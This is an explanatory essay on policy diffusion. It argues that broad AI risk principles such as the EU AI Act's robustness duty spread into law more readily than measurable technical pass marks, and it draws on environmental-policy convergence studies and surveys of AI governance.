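# Why broad AI risk framings spread into law while specific technical requirements stall

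## What separates a broad framing from a technical requirement, and how does each get into law?

In 2024 the European Union adopted the AI Act, the first comprehensive law on how companies and public bodies build, sell and use AI systems. Lawmakers elsewhere have written statutes in much the same terms, with duties that grow with the level of risk and requirements that systems be robust and that people be able to step in. Far fewer of these statutes set a numerical requirement or a test that an inspector could run on a particular product.

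A framing describes a problem in a way that suggests how to respond, such as "AI should be regulated according to risk". A technical requirement is a duty precise enough that a test can show whether someone has met it. Much AI law falls between the two, in principles like "systems shall be robust", which are binding but don't specify how robust is enough.

### Robustness, from framing to pass mark

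In machine learning, robustness means roughly that a model keeps performing well when its inputs differ from its training data. For example, a model that reads a hospital's X-rays well can begin to make mistakes when the hospital buys a new machine that produces slightly different images. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) uses a case like this to compare what researchers mean by robustness with what the Act requires.

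The broadest framing is that AI carries risks and the law should treat each use according to how large its risks are. The European Commission's *AI Act* page shows this as a pyramid with four levels. Banned practices such as social scoring are at the top, followed by high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, and then two levels of lesser risk. The framing shapes the whole law, but it contains no specific rule that a company could break or an official could check. Once legislators turn it into a list of uses, an official can check whether a product is on the list, though the list doesn't show how well the product works.

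A principle is one step more specific than a broad framing. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and its fourth paragraph requires them to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. These demands differ, but Nolte and colleagues read the second as spelling out the first, so that appropriate robustness means as much robustness as possible. They also point out that this leaves room for judgment, because the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must weigh the system's purpose, the state of the art and the Act's other requirements, and Article 9 allows some remaining risk. The Act never defines robustness and gives no measure of the "consistent" performance it also requires.

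The third paragraph of Article 15 requires the provider to declare in the instructions for use the system's accuracy and the metrics used, so an inspector can check that they are there. But the Article gives her no way to determine whether the declared level is high enough. If she thinks it is too low, she can argue the point but has no measurement to settle it.

Many of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems concern a company's processes and documents rather than risks specific to AI. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, split Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements and had four raters sort them. The raters classed 40 as concerning how a company organises its processes, 20 as concerning documents, and only 27 as directly addressing a risk specific to AI. The last figure is rough because the raters were all AI engineers or researchers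 at one institution and agreed least about that group. The document requirements are often easy to check, such as whether the instructions include the provider's contact details. On accuracy and robustness, Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that legislators chose to leave the technical detail to others.

The third rung names a metric. According to Nolte and colleagues, researchers usually measure robustness as the difference between a model's accuracy on ordinary data and its accuracy on altered data. The smaller the difference, the more robust the model. A regulator with that definition can demand a figure and compare two products.

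Accuracy can be measured in several ways, and the Act leaves the choice to the provider. Suppose a CV sorter reads 1,000 applications, 50 of them from suitable people. It picks out 40 of the 50 and wrongly selects 10 others, so it gets 980 decisions right, or 98%. Then applicants start using a new CV template. Now the sorter finds only 20 of the 50, again with 10 wrong selections, and gets 960 decisions right, or 96%. The share of suitable people it finds has halved, from 80% to 40%, but the share of correct decisions has fallen by only two points, so the sorter could look robust on that measure. A sorter that rejected everybody would get 95% of decisions right both times and show no drop at all.

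The bottom rung therefore needs an operational criterion that specifies a measured quantity, a test procedure and a pass mark. For example, the CV sorter might have to find at least 75% of the suitable candidates in a fixed set of 10,000 applications held by a testing body, and wrongly select no more than 2% of the rest (these figures are again invented). When the testers reformat the same applications in five specified layouts, neither figure may worsen by more than a set margin. The provider repeats the test before each release. An inspector can then determine whether the system passes, and an inspector in another country should reach the same result.

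She still cannot check a sixth layout or whether 75% was the right number. The drafters also have to specify what goes into the test. Nolte and colleagues stress that the Act regulates whole systems while researchers mostly test models, and a system may have a backup that catches what its model misses.

### Two meanings of "standard"

The word "standard" can confuse readers who move between law and engineering, because legal theorists use it for vague legal commands, as opposed to precise "rules". A ban on driving with more than 0.08% blood alcohol is a rule, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, because a court works out what it required only after the crash. Article 15 is a standard in this legal sense.

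Lawyers and engineers use "standard" in nearly opposite senses. Legal scholars use it for a rule that leaves the details open, while engineers mean a published specification agreed in a standards body, often full of dimensions and test methods, and voluntary unless a law gives it force. An engineer who reads that legislators prefer standards may therefore think they prefer detailed specifications. It is safer to call the lawyers' standards "open-ended rules" and their rules "precise rules", and to keep "technical standard" for the engineers' documents.

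### How a framing travels

Framings and principles can enter law by copying. The word "robustness" went from a guideline into the Act this way before anyone had settled what it measured. Nolte and colleagues trace it to 2019, when an expert group appointed by the Commission published ethics guidelines with a principle called "technical robustness and safety", which included resilience to attack. A later Commission white paper listed attacks under "robustness and accuracy". The first draft of the Act moved attacks to cybersecurity, yet one recital (an explanatory passage before the articles) still puts them under technical robustness, which Nolte and colleagues suspect is a leftover.

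*State of the art*, a review of environmental policy research by Holzinger, Jörgens and Knill, distinguishes the terms political scientists use for the ways policies move between governments. One is policy transfer, which the review defines, following David Dolowitz and David Marsh, as using knowledge about policies or institutions in one political system to develop them in another. For example, a ministry that studies the EU's risk categories and adopts them without the fines is engaging in policy transfer. Researchers who study transfer usually follow one or a few countries closely and look at how the policy changes on the way.

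Policy diffusion is the spread of a policy among many governments, where earlier adoptions influence later ones. Some scholars include any channel of influence, even a treaty obligation or pressure from a stronger country, while others reserve the term for voluntary adoption. Diffusion researchers study the pattern across the whole group, and the total number of adopters often follows an S-shaped curve over time.

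Policy convergence means that policies grow more alike, whatever the cause. Transfer and diffusion may produce it, but governments facing the same problem may also reach the same answer independently. Similar wording in twenty AI laws is therefore weak evidence of copying. Transfer can also happen without much convergence, because a government may change what it borrows.

Another distinction in this research matters more for AI. Holzinger and colleagues record whether a government has adopted a policy, which instrument it uses, and the exact value it sets. For sulphur in petrol, the instrument might be a legal maximum or a tax, and the value might be 10 milligrams per kilogram. Two countries can both regulate sulphur but use different instruments and set different values. Holzinger and colleagues complain that diffusion studies record only whether a measure is adopted and ignore how similar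 the measures are. They set out to fill this gap with data on forty environmental policies in 24 countries.

A count of jurisdictions with a robustness duty for AI would include the EU, which places a binding requirement on providers. But that requirement doesn't specify how robust a system must be.

### How technical content gains legal force

Somebody has to fill in the blank, and law has several ways of letting them.

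A legislature can write a numerical limit into the statute itself, as it does with blood alcohol, or leave that to an agency. The US Congress told the car-safety regulator to issue requirements "in objective terms", and the regulator wrote a frontal-crash rule that specifies the barrier, the dummy and a maximum head-injury score of 700. Delegation produced a highly specific requirement without Congress needing the technical knowledge to write it.

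A law can also refer to a document that somebody else wrote. Many US states give legal force to the National Electrical Code, which a private association drafts and revises through committees that include electricians and engineers.

Courts decide what a broad standard requires after harm has occurred. When someone sues over an injury, the court may have to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, and its answer gives later defendants some idea of what to do. Industry practice counts as evidence, but courts need not accept it. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. At the time, few tug owners supplied radios and no rule required them.

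The EU has a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the broadly capable kind behind chatbots. The Commission has endorsed it as a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the AI Act. A code can be as open-ended as the law it supports. Under one commitment in this code, for example, providers allocate four kinds of responsibility for managing risk, from oversight to assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is devoted to interpreting that commitment and includes a checklist.

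### The European route, step by step

For high-risk AI systems, the EU relies mainly on harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. According to a European Ombudsman document on these standards, EU product laws since 1985 have set only "essential requirements" and left the detail to standards. One AI standard has now been through every stage of this process.

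Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. Like Article 15, it sets a duty and leaves the detail for later.

The Commission then sends a request to the standards bodies, in this case CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standards. It did so while the Act was still a proposal and later amended the request to match the final law. The request covers ten areas, including robustness, accuracy, human oversight and quality management. The original deadline was 30 April 2025.

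JTC 21, a joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts from industry, academia and civil society join it through their national standards bodies, while Commission officials observe but do not write the text. The committee could in principle have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, since the EU prefers international standards where they fit. But the Commission judged that that standard's aims did not match the Act's and requested a new one. The draft, *prEN 18286*, went out for public comment on 30 October 2025, already six months past the deadline. CEN and CENELEC adopted the finished standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

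If the Commission then finds that the standard reflects the legal requirements, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. It did so for EN 18286 on 14 October 2026.

Once a standard is cited, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must treat the company as meeting the legal duties the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. The standard stays voluntary, but a company that chooses another method must show that the method satisfies the law. Codes of practice do not carry this presumption, so companies have a strong reason to want standards and to care who writes them.

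As a fallback, Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, and no suitable standard is likely to arrive within a reasonable time. Following these specifications brings the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. A provider that doesn't follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, and the Commission must withdraw them once it cites a harmonised standard on the same subject. When the AI standards ran late, though, the EU postponed the high-risk duties through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026.

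Under Article 40, the presumption also applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", and EN 18286 covers how a company runs itself. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it mainly as a route to conformity with Article 17. A company can follow every clause and still have no numerical limit on how far its CV sorter's performance may drop when applicants change templates. Such a limit would belong in the standard on robustness, which the Commission lists separately.

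## Do general rules spread further than the specific ones beneath them?

The EU has a binding duty of robustness but sets no threshold for meeting it. If other jurisdictions look the same, that would be only partial evidence that general rules spread more easily than specific ones, because arithmetic alone would produce some of the gap even if governments copied numerical thresholds as readily as broad principles.

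The number of countries with a rule can only fall or stay the same as the rule gets more specific, because any country with the specific rule also has the general one. For example, a country that limits zinc in factory waste water to 2 milligrams per litre also has a numerical limit on zinc and a policy on zinc in waste water. Likewise, a duty to make AI systems robust is bound to be at least as common as a duty to pass a particular robustness test.

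The arithmetic does not determine how large the drop is. If 24 countries have a zinc policy, 23 of them might share a limit, or two might. The arithmetic also does not determine whether the drop shrinks as late adopters set numerical limits, or whether a general rule, such as a clause on sustainable development, spreads further than a specific one that is not nested beneath it, such as a limit on car exhaust. Answering these questions requires counting, and environmental law has a much longer record than AI law.

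### Forty policies in 24 countries

*Environmental Policy Convergence* (Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer, 2008) compared forty environmental policies across 24 countries in 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000. The countries were fourteen of the EU's members in 2000, five from central and eastern Europe, Norway, Switzerland, the United States, Mexico and Japan. Experts in each country filled in a questionnaire, and the researchers checked the answers against existing databases.

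They could compare all 40 policies on presence (whether a country had the policy at all), 28 on the main instrument, and 21 on the setting (the exact value of a limit or tax).

The average policy existed in 11% of the countries in 1970, 26% in 1980, 46% in 1990 and 78% in 2000.

Adoption rates can't show how alike the policies were, so the researchers also compared the countries two at a time, which gives 276 pairs. A pair scored 1 on presence if both countries had the policy and 1 on instruments if both used the same kind. On settings the score ran from 1 for identical limits down to 0 for the pair furthest apart, with extreme values trimmed. If neither country had the policy, the pair scored 0, since there was nothing to compare. These are the average scores:

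| | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence (40 policies) | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Instrument (28 policies) | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Setting (21 policies) | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

All three scores rose in every decade. In 2000, settings scored about half as high as presence, and the gap between them had grown from 0.13 in 1990 to 0.32. The settings score in 2000 was close to the presence score in 1990, a lag of roughly ten years. Pairs of EU members were more alike on all three measures, but they had a gap too, scoring 0.74 for presence and 0.43 for settings in 2000.

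The table's rows are hard to compare because they cover different sets of policies. Instruments score higher than presence until 1990, which would be impossible if both rows covered the same policies, because two countries that share an instrument must both have the policy. A rough correction using the published adoption rates gives a presence score of about 0.73 in 2000 for the 21 policies that have settings. The settings score is 0.33, so the gap is somewhat wider than the table shows.

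Zinc in waste water is one case behind such averages. *Degree and direction of environmental policy convergence*, by Knill, Sommerer and Holzinger, reports that six of the 24 countries had a policy on it in 1970 and 23 had one in 2000. By 2000 all of these policies relied mainly on mandatory limits or bans, whereas earlier adopters had also used taxes, planning and information schemes. The paper plots a numerical limit for only two countries in 1970 and sixteen in 2000, though sixteen is a minimum because some of the missing limits may exist in units that don't compare. The share of zinc policies with a usable number still rose from a third to about 70%, so the gap between having a policy and having a numerical limit was slowly closing for zinc.

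Countries that acted on the same problem often chose different instruments. Mandatory limits and bans were the main instrument in 66% of cases in 1980 but 52% in 2000, as subsidies and information schemes became more common. By 2000, eleven countries relied on subsidies or tax reductions to promote renewable electricity, and nine relied on a legal obligation to buy it. Three countries had a policy on carbon dioxide from heavy industry in 1990, each with a different instrument, and by 2000 seven kinds of instrument were in use.

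### Did the numbers themselves converge?

The pair scores suggest that limits became steadily more alike, but the coefficient of variation shows much weaker convergence. It divides the spread of the limits (their standard deviation) by their average, so a lower figure means more agreement. Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2014), in *Is there convergence of national environmental policies?*, put the average coefficient across the 21 settings at 0.73 in 1980, 0.72 in 1990 and 0.68 in 2000. For the countries that already had a limit in 1990, it fell from 0.70 to 0.62 over the following decade.

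Part of the disagreement comes from how the pair method treats a missing policy. Two countries without limits score 0, and once both adopt limits they usually score above 0, however much those limits differ. Much of the rise from 0.07 to 0.33 must therefore reflect countries adopting any limit at all, which is closer to the spread of a policy than to agreement on its content.

The coefficient of variation has faults too. Holzinger and colleagues warn that one or two extreme countries can push it up while the rest converge, and that it changes as new countries join the group. It can also rise when limits converge but become very strict. If two countries cap a pollutant at 0.4 and 0.2 and later at 0.06 and 0.01, the gap between them shrinks to a quarter of its original size, but the coefficient more than doubles, from 0.33 to 0.71, because the average falls even faster. This probably happened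 with lead in petrol. All 24 countries regulated it by 2000, and the average limit had fallen by more than 90% since 1970, but the coefficient rose sharply in the 1990s.

The pair method errs in the opposite direction. It measures each distance against the range of limits at that date, so if every country moved halfway towards the average, the scores would not change. Neither measure reliably shows how far the numerical limits converged, but both are consistent with the 2014 chapter's conclusion that settings converged less than adoptions did. The researchers had predicted this, partly because, given the nesting described earlier, similar settings are a stricter standard than similar policies.

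Some limits did converge strongly, most clearly those on car exhaust. In 1980 fourteen of the countries had comparable limits on carbon monoxide, averaging about 31 grams per kilometre. During the 1980s the Scandinavian countries, Austria and Switzerland adopted the American limits, which were stricter than the EU's, and the coefficient of variation rose from 0.30 to 1.03. Then the EU tightened its own rules. By 2000, 22 countries had comparable limits, the average was 2.8 grams, and the coefficient was down to 0.27. The American limit was by then weaker than the EU's, and Hungary had replaced its weak limit with the strict European one.

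The limits converged mainly because EU law fixed them. On most environmental matters, the EU set a minimum and let member states go further, but since catalytic converters arrived in 1989 it has set car exhaust limits that member states may neither loosen nor tighten. Exhaust limits on nitrogen oxides also converged in the 1990s. But binding law did not always bring convergence, since limits on lead in petrol and sulphur in gas oil diverged in the same decade, at least as measured by the coefficient of variation.

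Holzinger and colleagues ran a regression across all the policies to separate the effect of binding international rules from that of mere contact between governments. The outcome was how many percentage points more similar a pair of countries became in a decade. Shared EU membership at the start of the decade went with about 3 extra points on presence and 4 on settings. Joining the same international agreements, weighted by how far these bound their members, also went with greater similarity on both, by nearly equal amounts.

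Contact between countries had a different effect. The researchers scored each pair on how many international bodies both countries belonged to, how long they had belonged, and how much exchange those bodies involved. A pair one standard deviation higher on this score gained about 6 extra points on presence but lost about 2 on settings, though the loss is only weakly significant. The researchers interpret this to mean that governments that meet and talk pick up policy ideas from one another, but much less often the specific numbers. Pairs with similar incomes and cultures converged more on settings, but the regression showed no reliable effect on presence.

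These are correlations among pairs of countries that overlap, because each country appears in 23 of them. The model explains 72% of the variation in presence but only 36% in settings. There are also counterexamples, since a government can copy an exact limit from a neighbour without a treaty requiring it. No binding international rule covered heavy metals in industrial waste water, yet the laggards raised their limits, and Hungary copied Germany's.

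Countries may also agree on a lax number. Sweden and Finland had strict early limits on coliform bacteria in bathing water. The EU then set a much weaker limit, and as member states adopted it, the average limit loosened more than sevenfold between 1970 and 2000. Knill and colleagues attribute this to scientific uncertainty about the right level. Such loosening was the exception, making up only 6% of all changes to settings in the study.

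### General and specific rules that are not nested

The forty policies also allow a comparison whose result is not guaranteed by arithmetic. Two of them are very general: a reference in legislation to sustainability, and a reference to the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that lawmakers may act before the evidence of harm is complete. None of the 24 countries had either in 1970. Each appeared in six countries by 1990, and by 2000 the sustainability reference appeared in 21 and the precautionary principle in 19.

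That is fast, but the exhaust limits spread just as fast in their first decade. Two countries had comparable limits on carbon monoxide on record in 1970, and fourteen did in 1980. By 2000, 22 countries had such a limit, more than had either of the two general references. Other precise policies spread less widely. Only nine countries had a recycling target for paper by 2000, and nine had one for glass.

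So a general rule need not spread further than a specific one when the two are separate. A rule's subject seems to have mattered more than whether it contained a number. Cars cross borders, and the EU had legislated on their exhaust since 1970. The exhaust limits had more time to spread than the principles did, and two general clauses are a small sample. But the comparison is enough to rule out the claim that precision by itself stops a rule from spreading.

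The study has limits that matter for AI. Its countries were nearly all industrialised, and it recorded laws on paper, not their enforcement. The United States came last with 17 of the forty policies, which Knill and colleagues suggest may reflect how much environmental law its states make. More important, every one of the 21 settings already had an agreed unit. Countries argued over how many grams of carbon monoxide per kilometre to allow, but for AI robustness they would also have to argue over what to measure.

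### Shared words in AI rules

Agreement on AI began with principles. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 84 documents from governments, companies, research bodies and others, and sorted their contents into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and the avoidance of harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

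No principle appeared in all 84 documents, and Jobin and colleagues found that documents using the same word differed over what it meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out. Most of these guidelines had no legal force, and the count gives equal weight to a company's web page and a government's report. Still, it shows that shortly before the first draft of the EU's AI Act, there was wide agreement on the names of a few principles.

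In a comparison of AI rules from seven jurisdictions, the Digital Policy Alert database lists 74 different requirements, which occur 744 times in all. Only three of the 74 appear in all seven jurisdictions.

Three out of 74 is not strong evidence of disagreement, because a single missing jurisdiction disqualifies a requirement. The 84 ethics documents agreed on nothing by the same test. The 744 uses are not good evidence of spread either. If each jurisdiction used each requirement once, the total could not exceed 518, so many of the uses must be repeats within one jurisdiction's rules. The comparison does show that drafters who share a vocabulary can still choose different duties from it. It does not show whether two jurisdictions that impose the same duty would accept the same evidence of compliance.

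### Twenty jurisdictions and almost no pass marks

The working paper *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026) examines that last question in the most detail. "Middle power" here means a jurisdiction that matters as a market or a rule-maker but has no company building the most capable models. The sample includes the EU, Britain, Japan, Korea, Kenya, Peru and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China.

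The team read the full text of each jurisdiction's laws, official guidance, strategies and pending bills, and kept 101 instruments that deal with general-purpose AI. From these they extracted every provision in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities (and detecting breaches), and reporting serious incidents. An empty cell in their table means that a completed search found no provision.

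The twenty cover similar topics, and sixteen have provisions in at least three of the four areas. They differ widely in legal force, and only 22% of the provisions are in binding law.

That 22% is easy to misread, because a binding duty can be vague and a voluntary toolkit can specify a test in detail. In this sample, only five of the twenty binding instruments define general-purpose AI or a close equivalent, compared with nearly half of the non-binding ones. Governments can be exact more easily when compliance is voluntary, and Singapore's voluntary testing framework, AI Verify, is one of the few government toolkits in the sample that name specific technical attacks to test for.

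Precision is easiest to check in the provisions on evaluation, of which Schwab and colleagues found 136 across sixteen jurisdictions. Six of these are in binding law, and four of the six require someone to carry out an evaluation. According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes this duty on a model's developer. But the body of the paper lists Article 30 of Korea's AI Framework Act, along with Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as applying to the model's developer. So at most two of the twenty jurisdictions have written a binding evaluation duty for developers, although France and Germany are bound by the EU's.

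The 136 provisions mention sixteen kinds of test or check, from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) to certification. Safety testing is the most common, appearing in 21 provisions. The great majority of provisions name a test without giving a benchmark, a threshold or a definition of failure. Most often the party being evaluated assesses itself, as 90 of the provisions allow. Schwab and colleagues conclude that these governments agree on requiring tests without settling "what passing one would mean".

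The subjects closest to alignment research are among the least covered. Controllability testing, which checks whether people can stop or override a system and whether it resists being shut down, appears in four provisions, three from the Australian state of New South Wales and one from India. None of the sample's 127 prohibitions specifies a capability level at which it takes effect.

Several governments, for example, share a concern about loss of control, but no two have written it down in the same way. Ethics documents in the Emirates say AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. The New South Wales framework covers limits on self-replication and a real-time kill switch. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions, and the EU's code of practice commits developers to a process for deciding when not to proceed. No single test could establish compliance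 with all four, because their requirements differ.

Some AI rules do include numbers. The EU and Korea use an amount of training computation to decide which models their rules cover. A few incident-reporting rules set deadlines: six hours in Indian cybersecurity guidelines, 72 hours in a Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts, and a graduated schedule in the EU's Act. But only six of 27 reporting provisions set a specific deadline, and most of the others use words such as "promptly" or don't mention timing. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. Setting a deadline in hours requires no new science, so the lack of such deadlines suggests that measurement problems are only part of the reason numbers are scarce.

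### How far the AI evidence reaches

Schwab and colleagues chose their twenty jurisdictions for regional spread and for languages the team could read, so the percentages describe only those twenty. The sample omits the United States, and therefore laws such as California's 2025 law on the largest models. The study also excludes AI laws that don't specifically concern general-purpose models, and anything on defence.

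The definitions and the four areas draw on the EU's AI Act, the OECD and the G7, and the paper acknowledges that this partly explains the EU's top position. A government that handled the same risks in an unfamiliar way could be recorded as not addressing them. One known gap is that duties to report near misses don't count as incident reporting, because the definition requires actual harm.

The study's count of provisions measures how much text there is, not how strong it is, because each section of a document counts as one record. The study also covers only texts, with no systematic evidence of what companies or regulators do. In some places that probably understates the force of soft rules. A Japanese expert told the team that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Bank supervisors' guidance works similarly, because a firm that ignores it will have to explain itself at the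 next inspection. Practice could also fall short of the text where a regulator has legal powers but no staff.

All of this evidence comes from single moments, which is its biggest weakness for judging whether the gap closes. The mapping stops at 30 July 2026, two years after the EU adopted its Act. A similar survey two years into environmental law would have found next to nothing at the level of settings. The score for 1970 is 0.00, and the score for 1980 is only 0.07. Car exhaust limits later converged almost completely, backed by a shared unit of measurement and a single binding number. Paper recycling targets also had an obvious unit, but 15 of the 24 countries still had no target in 2000.

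## What makes a policy easy for another government to copy?

Most countries in the environmental study had no paper recycling target, although such a target is easy to write. By 2003, all but one of 43 industrialised and eastern European countries had an environment ministry, which is a much larger undertaking. Political scientists explain such differences partly by governments' reasons for copying one another and partly by features of the policies themselves. Their work also shows how one country can copy a legal phrase from another without the technical content that would make it enforceable.

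### Why governments copy

Researchers usually list four mechanisms: learning, competition, coercion and emulation.

Learning means that officials look abroad for a policy that works. Busch and Jörgens (2005), in *The international sources of policy convergence*, report that the French government commissioned a study of how six European countries promoted renewable electricity, to find an approach that would suit France. France then drew on Germany's feed-in tariff, which guarantees a fixed price for renewable power, as did Switzerland, Austria, Greece and the Czech Republic. Officials who learn this way tend to copy a policy's content as well as its aim, because the content is what worked.

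Competition means that a government reacts to how another country's policy affects its own firms or tax revenue. It may cut a tax because a neighbour has done so, or adopt a trading partner's product rule so its exporters can sell one design in both markets. The details matter here too, because an exporter gains little from two laws that share a principle but require different tests.

Coercion means that a stronger party makes adopting a policy a condition of something else. From 1992 the World Bank required governments to prepare a national environmental action plan before it would lend to them. By 2003 all eighteen central and eastern European countries in Busch and Jörgens's data had such a plan. Only ten had a sustainable development strategy, which the United Nations had asked for without attaching any money. How much of a policy's content spreads through coercion depends on what the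 stronger party checks. If a lender only asks to see a plan, governments can comply with a vague one, and Busch and Jörgens note that environmental plans differed markedly in how specific their goals were.

Emulation means copying in order to look like a responsible government. Eleven of the eighteen eastern countries set up an environment ministry within three years of becoming sovereign, while they were short of money and officials and had more urgent problems. Busch and Jörgens interpret the ministries as a signal to the rest of the world. Kern, Jörgens and Jänicke (2001), in *The Diffusion of Environmental Policy Innovations*, observe that governments' first versions of a foreign practice were often more symbolic than practical, such as an environmental authority with hardly any staff or budget, or a national strategy with vague goals.

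Emulation is therefore the mechanism most able to spread a phrase without the technical requirements behind it. A government that wants to be seen regulating AI responsibly gets much of the benefit just by using the words "risk-based" and "robust", because outsiders can read the words and few will ask about the tests. Coercion can do the same if the stronger party checks only that a law exists. Learning and competition are less likely to, because they give a government reasons to care about the details. This is an inference from how the mechanisms work, but it fits Holzinger and colleagues' finding that governments with more contact became more alike in which policies they had, but not in the limits they set.

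Real cases mix the mechanisms. In 1998 the European Commission said it preferred quotas for renewable electricity to feed-in tariffs, and drafted a directive that would have banned the tariffs. Denmark moved to quotas because it expected them to become the EU standard. But Germany and Spain resisted, and the final directive left the choice to governments.

Researchers also use the terms differently, and some use "emulation" for slow, careful copying, which is closer to learning. They have not settled which mechanism matters most. Matthews and Boehmke (2026), in *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy*, reviewed 25 years of work on US states published in one journal and report that scholars agree states look to one another but still have open questions about why.

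### Measuring the speed of spread

One way to study what makes a policy easy to copy is to look at the shape of its adoption curve. Boushey (2012), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and the Diffusion of Innovations*, examined the curves of 81 policies that had spread among US states, using a model that Frank Bass published in 1969 to describe sales of new consumer goods.

Let F be the share of the eventual adopters that have adopted so far. The mixed-influence model gives its rate of change as

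dF/dt = (a + rF)(1 − F)

The last bracket is the share still to adopt. The number a measures external influence, a push that acts on every state however many others have already moved, such as a federal mandate or a national scandal. The number r measures internal influence, which grows as adopters accumulate. (Boushey writes the equation in numbers of states and calls the internal coefficient b, but his estimates are on the scale used here.)

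If r is zero, adoption is fastest at the start and then tails off. If a is zero, adoption follows an S-shaped curve, and the ratio of adopters to non-adopters, F/(1 − F), grows exponentially at rate r. Going from 10% to 90% adoption raises this ratio 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9, which takes ln(81)/r years, or about 4.39/r. That is 8.8 years for a policy with r = 0.5 and 4.4 years for one with r = 1.

Boushey picks out four policies as illustrations. The last column below is calculated from his estimates using both parts of the model.

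| Policy | External (a) | Internal (r) | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amber Alert | 0.000 | 3.01 | 1.5 |
| Mandatory motorcycle helmets | 0.314 | 0.96 | 2.6 |
| Charter schools | 0.018 | 0.63 | 6.5 |
| Restaurant smoking bans | 0.014 | 0.19 | 19 |

Helmet laws spread quickly because the federal government tied highway money to them. Without that push, internal spread alone would have taken 4.6 years. The Amber Alert, a system for broadcasting news of abducted children, spread fastest with no external push that the model can detect.

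Across all 81 policies, a averaged 0.02 and r averaged 1.03, with r ranging from 0.03 to 4.75. Eight child welfare policies averaged an r of 1.28, while five that licensed professions averaged 0.27. At 4.39/r, those averages correspond to about three and a half years and sixteen years. Boushey argues that protecting children is popular and easy to understand, whereas licensing and smoking rules draw organised opposition, and licensing also attracts little public interest. The statistical support is weak, because the groups contain only three to eight policies each and the differences in r are significant only at the 10% level.

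The sample also leaves out much of the evidence relevant to rules that stall. Boushey included only policies that at least ten states had adopted, so a policy that only three states tried cannot appear. The estimation also failed for many other policies, apparently because of long gaps between rounds of adoption. The curve can't be used to tell why states adopted a policy, because states that copy one another and states that react separately to the same news over several years could produce much the same S-shape.

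### Complexity and fit

Another approach is to compare the policies themselves. The sociologist Everett Rogers, who studied how new ideas and products spread, listed five attributes that affect whether people adopt an innovation. In the Open University's summary, these are relative advantage (whether it seems better than what it replaces), compatibility with the adopter's values and experience, complexity, trialability (whether one can test it first) and observability (whether one can see how others benefit from using it).

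A duty to make AI systems robust does well on some of Rogers's criteria. It fits existing product-safety law, and a legislator can understand it in one reading. A required pass mark on a test is more complex, because someone has to explain what the test measures and which laboratory could run it. But its results are easier to observe, since another government can see how many products failed. Overall, the criteria don't clearly favor either policy.

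Makse and Volden (2011), in *The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations*, applied the list to 27 criminal justice policies that spread among US states between 1973 and 2002. They found that a policy's advantage over its predecessor, its complexity and its compatibility with past practice all affected how likely states were to adopt it. These attributes also affected how much adoption by neighbouring states mattered and how much states learned from one another. Different policies may therefore spread through different mechanisms, which a study that pools many policies can miss.

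Those results come from one field in one country, so they may not hold for AI law. Later work shows that results can depend heavily on which policies are studied. Menon and Mallinson (2022), in *Policy Diffusion Speed*, re-examined a related claim, that complexity and salience (how much public attention a policy gets) together govern the speed of adoption. They used the State Policy Innovation and Diffusion database, which combines several older collections and covers more than 700 policies. Attention did less to speed up the adoption of complex policies, but the size of these effects differed substantially from one collection to another.

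This may be because the collections hold very different kinds of law. One consists mostly of certification requirements for professions, another of nonpartisan model laws from the Uniform Law Commission, and a third of agreements between states. Menon and Mallinson also reweighted the data to resemble a hypothetical full population of state policies, and their main results held. Complexity probably slows the spread of policies, but drafters of AI law have no single estimate of how much.

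### Who has already adopted it

In the United States, the kind of states that have already adopted a law now predicts where it will spread next better than geography does. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) examines 602 state laws from the 1950s to 2020. For each state that had not yet adopted a law, it measures whether the earlier adopters included more of the state's neighbours, or more states with similar populations or politics, than expected by chance.

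Up to the 1990s, adoption by nearby states was the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a law. In the 2010s its coefficient was 0.42, much as before, but adoption by states under the same party's full control had a coefficient of 0.64. A state in that decade had about a 5% chance of adopting a given law in a given year. That rose to about 7% if far more of its neighbours had adopted the law than chance would predict, and to about 9% if far more of the states run by its own party had. States with divided governments did not follow other divided states.

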